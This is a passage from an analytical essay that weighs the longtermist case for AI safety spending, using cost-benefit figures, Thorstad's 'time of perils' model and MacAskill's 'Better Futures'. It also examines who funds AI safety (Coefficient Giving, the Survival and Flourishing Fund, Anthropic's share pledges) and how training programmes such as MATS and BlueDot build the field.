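Shulman and Thornley make a more cautious calculation of the same kind in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. Because the world has fewer than 9 billion people, an American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points over a decade therefore saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade and is discounted at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion. Their proposed measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion. With assumptions they consider more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million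 per life and 3% discounting), the benefit is over $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

These calculations assume that there is enough risk to remove. Shulman and Thornley mostly use Ord's estimates, which they combine into a 17% risk over the century and 1.85% over a decade. The package would have to remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk. To make this plausible, they ask readers to imagine thousands of worlds that fit our present evidence and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That's a reasonable approach, but the answer is still a judgment. The calculations also assume that people value reducing large shared dangers the same way they value reducing small personal ones. The $3.4 trillion comes to $10,000 for every American, including children, and a family of four might well be unwilling to pay $40,000.

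Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise for the package, only about $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and nearly all the rest is for pandemics. By their most cautious valuation, the $10 billion is worth spending if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. A donor who could instead save lives with bednets for $5,500 each would need a much larger reduction. To match the bednets, the $10 billion would have to save 1.8 million lives in expectation, which means reducing the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by about one in 2,750.

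Between those two numbers, AI safety is good value for the American taxpayer but not for a donor who counts only present lives. Someone who thinks $10 billion would reduce the risk by one in 1,000 doesn't need longtermism to justify either government spending or donations. Someone who thinks it would reduce the risk by one in 10,000 can still justify lobbying Congress without longtermism, but would have to count future generations to justify moving a donation from malaria to AI.

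### How much should the living give up?

A government that fully accepted the longtermist argument would spend far more than $3.4 trillion. If 100 trillion people are still to come, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 100 billion of them in expectation. At $10 million each, that is worth more than 8,000 years of the world's current output. Nobody proposes to spend this much, but the figure shows why Shulman and Thornley think the argument goes too far. Voters would throw out a government that took it as a guide. Such a government, they write, might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from risky research, build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, and fund it all by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care and parks.

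Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they advise longtermists to ask governments, in private as well as in public, only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. Their one exception is that if Americans cared enough about future generations to pay $5 a year each for shelters that would help survivors rebuild, the government should spend the resulting $1.65 billion a year on shelters.

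They think longtermists would lose little by this restraint, because the best measures pass the ordinary test anyway and each further measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose an engineered germ has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point of risk, and then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point.

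This is convincing for pandemics, where there are many cheap and partly overlapping precautions. It is less convincing for AI if research is not enough and the only effective precaution is a long delay to the technology. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that people who care only about the living may want advanced technology to come quickly, because it might cure ageing before they die.

Suppose safe and very capable AI would soon end most deaths from disease and old age. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay would lead to up to 60 million deaths. If the delay reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of the 8 billion people alive, and someone who counted only them should accept it. The same person should refuse a second year that reduced the risk by only half a point, since it would save only 40 million. Bostrom's utilitarian would accept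 the second year, because half a point is worth 5 million years of waiting. MacAskill raised the same worry in a reply to Alexander, saying that people who become interested in AI because of its effects on their own lives may decide that the benefits outweigh the danger and try to speed it up.

The dangers also rank differently under the two outlooks. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that one permanently destroys humanity's prospects at only 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore an excellent way to save people alive today, but it does fairly little to protect the far future. With a fixed budget, a strong longtermist would move money from preventing nuclear war to reducing the risks from AI and pandemics.

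### Does a dangerous future have less value?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants most of the longtermists' ethics but disputes their calculations. In *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023), he challenges the combination of believing that existential risk is very high and believing that reducing it is astronomically valuable. He shows that the first belief often undermines the second, although most people assume the first supports the second.

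Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

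Now suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after, which comes to v/r. The gain is

fr × v/r = fv

A higher risk r means there is more danger to remove but also a shorter expected future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Eliminating it for this century is worth only v, the value of one full century.

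That may still be a great deal, since v might be 10 billion lives, but it is no longer astronomical. If Greaves and MacAskill's calculation used a constant risk of 20% and 10 billion lives a century, surviving this century would be worth 50 billion lives instead of 100 trillion. The $100 donation that saved 100 lives would then save 0.05, making it twice as good as bednets instead of 4,000 times as good.

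Thorstad tries several ways of restoring the larger value. If the Nth century from now is worth N² times v, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 49,950v when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5v when it is 20%. Without that growth in value, an action that removes a tenth of the risk in every future century is worth five-ninths of v at a 20% risk. A high estimate of the risk remains the main obstacle to restoring the larger value.

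The best reply is that the risk will not stay constant. Carl Sagan, the American astronomer, described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If humanity gets through, it may be safe for a very long time. Thorstad works this out too. Let the dangerous period last N centuries, and let S be the value of the safe period that follows. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

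fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S

The first part is always less than v. In the second part, fr is the chance that the action saves humanity this century, and (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries. With a 20% risk, two dangerous centuries and a 0.1% risk afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk gives a 2% chance of saving humanity. Multiplying by an 80% chance of surviving the second century and by the 999v that follows gives about 16v. Other assumptions give very different answers:

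| Risk per century after the danger passes | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

So the longtermist argument works only if the period of danger is short and humanity is almost completely safe afterwards. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect this. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united, but Thorstad thinks Ord gives too little detail, and that unity alone would make governments care perhaps twenty times as much about extinction, which is many times less than the argument requires. Leopold Aschenbrenner, later a researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2020 that richer societies would spend more on safety and less on risky growth. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come more from new technology than from consumption,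 and that governments rarely spend the amounts that are optimal in an economist's model. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Thorstad sees no reason why a superintelligent machine that had conquered Earth couldn't also defeat a small colony on Mars.

These are good answers, but many people who worry about AI think that AI, if made safe, will end the time of perils, for example by helping a single authority control every other danger. Thorstad mentions this possibility, the most important one here, in a footnote and sets it aside as too large a subject for the paper. It is far from certain, and a single authority with that much power would itself be dangerous. But a longtermist doesn't need to be certain. Someone who gives only a 10% chance to the most favourable case in the table, where the action is worth 160v, should still value the action at 16v or more. Thorstad's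 result shows that high risk alone cannot make the far future decisive, and that longtermists who focus on AI are relying heavily on their expectations about what happens after AI arrives.

### Cluelessness, long odds and people who never exist

Another objection is that we have no idea what our actions will do in a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who would probably not have thought of promoting science and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. Our own plans may look just as misguided to our descendants. Greaves and MacAskill's best reply is that we can be uncertain about an action's effects and still have some idea whether it will do more good than harm. Money for AI safety could backfire, but they think it is too pessimistic to consider that as likely as success. This seems fair for much technical research, but more doubtful for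 political campaigns or for work that speeds up AI development by making AI more useful.

Another worry is about long odds. Given a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (a billion billion), most people would save the 1,000, even though the gamble has an expected value of a million lives. Greaves and MacAskill regard this worry as one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail. They reply partly with a theorem by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, which shows that every alternative also has an unattractive implication. Anyone who never takes such gambles must either refuse even enormous gains because they bring a slightly higher risk, or accept that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

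The more practical reply is that the probabilities are not that small. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion has a one in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, and people wear seat belts to guard against risks of one in a million. This argument is stronger for governments than for individuals. A donor who gives $10,000 has a one in ten billion chance of averting a catastrophe, and may reasonably think the money is better spent on bednets.

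Many people also think that failing to create someone wrongs nobody. If so, extinction is terrible for those who die in it, but the absence of the 100 trillion people who would have lived later adds nothing to the harm. Greaves and MacAskill have a good answer for AI catastrophes, which need not leave the future empty. A dictator might use AI to rule forever, or an AI might fill the galaxy with conscious machines, and then it would matter how well the dictator's subjects or the machines lived. This answer doesn't cover the simplest AI disaster, in which everyone dies and nothing conscious follows. In that case, anyone who sees no wrong in failing to create people has to base their concern on the interests of the living.

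Discounting future welfare would defeat the argument even more quickly. Greaves and MacAskill admit that a modest discount rate would be enough, though few philosophers defend one.

### What should longtermists want from AI?

The recent literature is mostly about how far longtermism extends, and longtermists have become more careful. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard arguments support only a minimal version, in which a few neglected risks make the far future decisive for a few choices. Many longtermists hold a broader version, in which the far future should guide nearly every important decision, even after society has spent heavily on the obvious risks. Greaves and Tarsney reach no firm conclusion about which version is more plausible. Greaves and MacAskill had already said they were unsure whether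 strong longtermism would still hold if the world spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

MacAskill has moved away from extinction as the main concern. In his reply to Alexander, he said he expected much of the future's value to be lost even if people kept control of AI, because somebody would use it to make bad values permanent. His essay series *Better Futures*, which Forethought published in 2025, develops this into a general argument. The expected value of the future is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future is if it does. If the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving civilisation would achieve only 10% of the value it could, the future's expected value is 8% of the best possible. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise this to 10%, while doubling the value a surviving civilisation achieves would raise it to 16%.

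The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that somebody knows how to make a distant civilisation twice as good and how to make the improvement last. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but people agree much less about what a near-perfect society would be like. MacAskill and four others discussed the choice with readers of the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025. The *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* included a sample question about whether any way of improving the future has as much moral support as preventing extinction.

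Work on AI depends most on longtermism when it addresses questions about the far future, such as who should govern other solar systems or what values a civilisation should hold in a million years. People who care only about those alive today have good reason to stop an AI from killing them or a general from using one to seize power, but they have much less reason to spend money now on these far-future questions.

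## Who pays for AI safety work, and what does the money buy?

Most of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then Asana, which makes software for organising work. The couple intend to give away the vast majority of their wealth while they are alive. Their foundation, Good Ventures, provides the money, and Coefficient Giving, a separate organisation, researches causes and recommends grants.

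Coefficient Giving began as Open Philanthropy, a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). By then it had made AI a priority, and that year it gave a grant to OpenAI. It changed its name on 18 November 2025. A coefficient is a multiplier, and the organisation hoped to multiply its effect by advising other rich people. When it announced the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) opened its programmes to outside donors and invited anyone planning to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch. It had already helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away over $4 billion.

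Outside donors gave over $100 million through Coefficient in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025, but the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the time of its renaming that most of this money had gone to global health. Coefficient still depends mainly on Moskovitz and Tuna for its AI funding. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, plus an unstated amount from dozens of other funders they advise.

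The growth has been very fast. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these totals:

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | over $150 million by September |

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. In March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because his staff might spend their time starting new organisations that would not need large sums until later. Coefficient says it sped up mainly because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because it expects a wave of new donors and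 wants organisations to be large enough to use those donors' money well.

### What the grants pay for

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that researches alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Redwood Research, known for work on AI control, will receive more than $70 million over two years. AI control means finding ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress and publishes the data, will get $68 million over three years, more than double what it received in the previous four years. Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, will get an initial $10 million for an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation.

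Most grants are much smaller. In 2025 the technical AI safety team made more than 200 grants worth $157 million in total, up from $46 million in 2024. The average grant in 2025 was less than $800,000. Open Philanthropy's list of grants includes $863,143 to Princeton University for a project led by Arvind Narayanan to develop a test of how well AI systems can do AI research. Narayanan is a prominent sceptic of the idea that superintelligence is close.

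The totals are for commitments, which may pay for several years of work. If the average grant lasts two years, $1 billion pays for $500 million of work a year. That is more than twice the $220 million that the field's 1,100 people would cost at $200,000 each, so the field must be growing, becoming more expensive, or both. Coefficient has urged the organisations it supports to hire, to pay salaries that can compete with those at AI companies, and to buy more computing power for experiments.

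Measuring what the work achieves is much harder. Berger's favourite example is MATS, a programme that trains people for careers in AI safety. It was a side project of some students linked to Stanford when Coefficient first gave it $250,000 in 2019, and its first group had five fellows. It now trains groups of around 100 several times a year, and it reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. This is good evidence that the money enlarged the field, but no funder has a measure of whether a larger field has made an AI catastrophe less likely. Coefficient acknowledges that formal estimates of a grant's cost-effectiveness are often of little use for global catastrophic risks, so it relies more on intermediate goals and its staff's judgment.

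A comparison with bednets at least shows how much the grants have to achieve. If bednets save a life for every $5,500 spent, the $160 million for Resolution could have saved about 29,000 people from malaria. For a donor who counts only the 8 billion people alive now, the grant does as much good if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one in 275,000. That is a small reduction for anyone who thinks the danger is around 10% and that research can reduce it. If the danger is one in 10,000, Resolution would have to remove almost 4% of it, which is a lot for a single organisation.

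### Other donors

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who supported the Singularity Institute, is the best-known other large donor. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn and a panel of recommenders each estimate how much good further money would do at each organisation, and the fund calculates the grants from these estimates. In 2025 it recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outsider's analysis based largely on the organisations' websites, estimates that about $29 million of this was for AI and $2.5 million for biosecurity. The fund planned to give between $10 million and $20 million in the main track of its 2026 round.

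In 2022 the FTX Future Fund briefly looked like a much larger second source of money, until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. The remaining funders include Longview Philanthropy, the Navigation Fund, Macroscopic Ventures, and Astralis. EA Funds, which collects donations from individuals and is now part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, has started a Transformative AI Fund with full-time staff. These funders also give to one another, so adding up their figures overstates the total. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, warns that its tables may count some money twice.

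### Does AI get more than global health?

In November 2026, two articles gave apparently opposite accounts of where effective altruists' money goes. Jacob Davis's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, reported that nearly $490 million of Coefficient's roughly $840 million in grants for 2025 went to long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development. Two weeks earlier, Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, had told the news agency AFP that for many years global health had received "much more money than AI" (quoted in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

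Davis was counting one funder in one year, while Robinson was talking about the whole movement over many years. The best figures for the whole movement are in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026), a Giving What We Can memo covering more than 70 organisations. The figures are rough, and Moore worked them out with some help from an AI model.

| Money counted, all for 2025 | Long-term or catastrophic risk | Global health |
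|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's published grants (Jacobin) | 58% | 18% |
| All Coefficient's giving (Moore) | about 50% | about 35% |
| All the organisations (Moore) | about 30% | about 50% |
| All except Coefficient (Moore) | about 10% | about 70% |

GiveWell accounts for most of the difference between Coefficient and the movement as a whole. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), it raised $616 million in 2025, of which $516 million came from individual donors and $100 million from Coefficient. All of GiveWell's grants go to global health, and Davis's count leaves out the money from GiveWell's individual donors.

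Moore's count also seems too low for Coefficient's own global health work. He took it from the *EA Grants Database*, which automatically collects the grants that funders publish. Coefficient says it directed over $1 billion in 2025, so at least $160 million is missing. Coefficient publishes some grants late and others never, and *Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025) revises an earlier analysis for the same reason. Moore probably also counts some grants as global health that the database lists separately, such as those for medical research.

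Global health received roughly 1.7 times as much as AI alone in 2025. A 35% share of Coefficient's $1 billion is $350 million for global health. GiveWell directed $427 million, about $300 million of it from donors other than Coefficient, which brings the total to about $650 million. For AI, Coefficient's $351 million and Tallinn's $29 million add up to $380 million, which may leave out some AI policy grants. In 2024, GiveWell alone directed $397 million, more than twice Coefficient's $168 million for AI.

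So Robinson was right about the past, but his claim is much less secure for 2026. In July, Coefficient raised that year's allocation for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving (2026) then announced its largest grant, $276 million for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, of which GiveWell paid $64 million. But GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) predicts total grants of around $1 billion or slightly more for the year, about what Coefficient alone expects to commit to AI. Global health probably still receives more than AI once Coefficient's other health grants are included, but no longer by a wide margin.

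Davis claimed more broadly that AI safety dominates the movement's organising. His figures show this only for the movement's largest funder, and even there AI and global health each received about $350 million in 2025. But the trend supports his claim, as catastrophic risks rose from about 20% of all the money Moore counted in 2024 to about 30% in 2025.

### What Anthropic's shares may add

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its first public shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its founders, its staff and the company itself have promised a great deal of this to charity. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reported the terms in *Fortune*. The table uses the listing price throughout:

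| Source | What it has promised | Value at $83 a share | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | 80% of their own shares | $112 billion | most founders' shares locked for up to a year |
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, already in the fund | $70 billion | no timetable |
| Employees | shares pledged by about half the staff | about $20 billion | most shares locked for up to 180 days |
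| Company matching | three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, one for one for newer staff | about $46 billion | no date announced |

The total is about $248 billion, roughly 60 times what Moskovitz and Tuna had given by the time Coefficient changed its name. The largest part, the founders' pledges, is also the least certain. In its filing for the listing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so any of the seven founders could legally give less or nothing. The seven are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). They would lose little control by keeping their pledges, since a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still take part in the founders' joint vote, which carries 50.1%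 of the voting power on most matters.

The value of the founders' pledge changes with the share price. Sataua's $80 billion was its value in late October, based on the latest private share price. About three weeks later, it was worth $112 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 and ended their first three days of trading at $87.64. The public fund could also grow, because Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set level.

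Shares that the founders and employees give away may still take years to reach a working charity. Many donors use donor-advised funds, accounts that give them a tax deduction immediately and let them choose the charities later. These funds don't have to pay out a minimum amount each year.

Little is known about which causes will benefit. There is some reason to expect the donors to favor effective altruism's methods. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* quotes Kaplan recalling a car journey with Dario Amodei, when both were doctoral students, in which they discussed how to investigate "what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good". But when Amodei explained the founders' pledge in January 2026, his concern was that AI would concentrate wealth in too few hands. Anthropic says its Public Benefit Fund may support charities or pay particular groups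 of people directly, and that this could include help for workers affected by AI. The company's recent commitments fall outside effective altruists' traditional causes: $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for fellowships that place early-career workers at non-profits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Funders are nevertheless planning around the possible windfall. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls the extra money for GiveWell a one-off surge, justified partly by future donations that depend on "some extremely volatile assets". It doesn't name the assets, but shares in AI companies are the obvious candidate. Coefficient Giving later described the money it expects for global health as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the fraction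 that soon goes to charity, and the fraction of those donations that goes to global health.

The same calculation gives a wide range for AI safety, though all the percentages here are invented. If the promised Anthropic shares keep their listing value, a fifth reaches charities within five years, and a tenth of that goes to AI safety, the field would receive $5 billion over that period, or $1 billion a year, as much as it gets from Coefficient now. If the shares instead lose half their value, 5% reaches charities, and AI safety gets 2% of that, the field would receive about $25 million a year, slightly less than it gets from Tallinn. An organisation that hires in expectation of the first outcome will have to dismiss most of those hires if the second occurs.

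### Money among friends

Davis argues that AI safety funding has become a way to support a small, privileged community. He says the money pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships where a self-selecting group of effective altruists study AI safety together. He adds that the cause fails the movement's own tests, because nobody has a reliable plan for making AI safe and a problem that concerns a company worth $1.5 trillion can hardly be neglected.

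The point about neglectedness is weak. Anthropic's valuation reflects the profits investors expect from AI, and is a poor guide to how much anyone spends on making it safe. On tractability, the lack of a complete solution doesn't show that more research is useless, and Coefficient thinks better AI models have made useful experiments easier to run. Davis is more persuasive when he says safety research often makes AI more capable. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly for safety, and it helped turn language models into popular products. Donors can avoid some of this problem by funding work that companies have little commercial reason to do.

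Every specialised field pays its specialists, but AI safety has few tests that show outsiders whether the work succeeds. Cancer researchers can show whether patients live longer, and GiveWell can point to trials of bednets. AI safety funding depends more on the judgment of people inside the field, many of whom know one another well. Berger disclosed in his letter that his wife had joined the staff of MATS. A typical grant in Coefficient's AI and biosecurity work now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient has also closed an open call for proposals so that its staff can spend more time looking for founders for organisations it thinks should exist. These changes make grants quicker and probably also favour people the staff already know. The grants to Narayanan and Tsimerman went outside this circle, but they are a small part of the total.

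The field's dependence on one funder is the more serious problem. Moore's percentages imply that all the other organisations combined moved at most about as much money as Coefficient did in 2025. A tenth of their money, or at most about $100 million, went to catastrophic risks. Coefficient supplied roughly $500 million, and therefore at least five-sixths of the total.

A funder this large can determine which ideas anyone pursues. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a forum post from December 2024, listed work that Coefficient was funding only partly or not at all. The list included most research on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason, and many think tanks outside the United States that did not want to seem under American influence. Tallinn's fund later recommended a grant to a network for agent foundations, according to the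 Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). A second donor can therefore keep a neglected line of research going, but Tallinn's $29 million in AI funding in 2025 was only a twelfth of Coefficient's, far too little to replace it.

Coefficient Giving agrees that AI safety needs other donors, and it now advises many of them. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that they would help to build a more effective coalition. *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says Coefficient wants global health and wellbeing to become "less dependent on any single funder, including us", partly to reduce the risk of groupthink. This reasoning applies even more strongly to AI safety, which has no equivalent of the Gates Foundation or Wellcome. But Coefficient's own AI giving has roughly tripled in a year, and unless other donors'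 giving has grown as quickly, the field has become more dependent on Coefficient.

Some effective altruists share the concern. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) praised the gift as likely to do enormous good but argued that it worsened the concentration of power, because the movement's two largest funders now relied on the same volatile source of wealth. The writer disclosed helping to run a rival health fund that could benefit from the argument.

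Donations from Anthropic's employees could help make the field less dependent on Coefficient's judgment, since thousands of people would each decide what to fund. The donations would also tie the field's funding more closely to the share price of one AI company. A group that wants governments to slow AI development, or that investigates Anthropic's models, would then be asking for money from people whose ability to give depends on Anthropic's success.

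## How did effective altruism shape AI safety organisations?

Most donations to AI safety go to salaries, so the field's character depends heavily on who takes the jobs. Effective altruists built many of the routes into those jobs, and they founded, staffed or funded many of the organisations that offer them. Few of these organisations now call themselves part of the movement, and many of their newer recruits have never belonged to it.

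### From student group to job

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology, joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows debates on web forums, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. The real path now has more formal stages. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how people first hear about the risk through a podcast or campus group. They then attend conferences and retreats, where many decide to work on it, before moving on to a training programme and then a job.

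Campus groups often begin with a reading course, which they call a fellowship. The effective altruism group at Purdue University added a first-week reading on "double crux", a rationalist technique in which two people who disagree look for a single point that would change both their minds. New members therefore learn the community's way of arguing along with its beliefs.

Many students then turn to 80,000 Hours for advice. It has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also researched careers in other causes. In 2025 it decided to put its new effort into AGI because it thought AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, few people were working on the risks, and there was still time to influence the technology before laws and norms were in place (*We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 2025). It kept its old articles online, but it now does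 little or no research on careers unrelated to AI and is more selective about listing such jobs. It referred people with other interests to organisations such as Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good.

80,000 Hours admitted that this change might not succeed. Some effective altruists worried that if AI progressed slowly, the charity would lose the trust it had earned over a decade of advising on many causes. Students who go to 80,000 Hours with an open mind, or with an interest in malaria, will now find that its newest and most prominent advice is about AI.

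The next step is usually an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, one of the main providers, grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, its first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022, and the organisation trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. It has raised $71 million, some of which pays for grants to people who want to leave their jobs and enter the field.

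After a course, the more ambitious students apply for a research fellowship, where they work full-time on a project with an experienced mentor. MATS pays its fellows $6,400 a month and covers their housing, meals and computing costs. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs a similar programme for people interested in policy. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports a record number of fellows for that year.

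| Programme | Length | People trained | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | 25 to 40 hours per course | over 10,000 in all | 25% of graduates reach "impactful roles" within six months |
| MATS | 12 weeks, often with an extension | 631 by August 2026 | 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security |
| GovAI | three months | 74 in 2025 | employers include Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute |

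If a quarter of BlueDot's 10,000 participants had gone to work at AI safety organisations, that would be 2,500 people, more than twice the 1,100 who worked at such organisations in 2025. So either "impactful roles" include many jobs elsewhere, or far fewer than 10,000 people count as graduates. The MATS figure is easier to interpret, but MATS chooses its fellows from a large number of keen applicants, and many fellows would probably have entered the field anyway. If, purely for illustration, half of the fellows now working in AI safety would have done so without MATS, the programme would have changed the careers of about 37 in every 100 fellows. None of the published figures compares fellows with similar people who just missed a place.

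Competition for AI safety fellowships and jobs is intense. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions, about 2,200 people applied for around 120 places in the summer 2026 programme, or about 18 for each place, and a language model removed the weakest applications before any mentor saw them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. A single job can attract 300 to 500 applicants, and some people move from one fellowship to the next without ever taking a permanent job.

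Personal contacts help people enter AI safety. One reader of the post about talent pipelines, who worked for an unrelated charitable funder, saw a vacancy at Coefficient Giving on LinkedIn and discovered that a college classmate worked there. The classmate encouraged the reader to apply and sent links to career advice. Coefficient rejected the reader for having no background in the field, so the reader took a BlueDot course to gain some. The reader thought there was very little chance of any of this happening without the classmate. Fellowships also provide contacts. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 said the programme had helped by improving their skills, 30 by strengthening their CVs, 24 through professional connections and 21 through a mentor's reference.

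Funders like these talent programmes partly because nobody is sure what else to fund. Hazell (2025), a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* that the field still lacked a clear strategy, and that capable people would be useful whichever strategy proved right. Three months of a fellow's salary also costs little compared with a career. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, replied that the return might be negative if the programmes were training people for Anthropic. Another reader answered that 80% of MATS alumni worked on AI safety and 10% on making AI more capable, while 27% worked at AI companies, on safety or otherwise. Whether that counts as success depends on whether safety research inside an AI company reduces the danger or helps the company develop AI faster.

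### Five organisations

The places where these people work range from laboratories to Washington think tanks. The following five are independent of the AI companies:

| Organisation | Founders | What it does | Early money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, around 2016 | Studies how governments and companies should manage AI | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Jason Matheny, a former head of research for the US intelligence agencies, in 2019 | Advises policymakers on AI, computer chips and China | $55 million from Open Philanthropy |
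| Redwood Research | Buck Shlegeris, Nate Thomas and Bill Zito, in 2021 | Develops methods of AI control | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for AI Safety | Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, in 2022 | Does technical research, trains newcomers and warns the public | Open Philanthropy |
| METR | Beth Barnes, in 2022, as a team within another research group | Measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete | Its parent group's donors, then $17 million through the Audacious Project, a funding programme run by TED |

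None of the five organisations describes itself as part of effective altruism, whereas 80,000 Hours still says the movement's principles have "deeply informed" its values. But all five have links to the movement or to the people around it.

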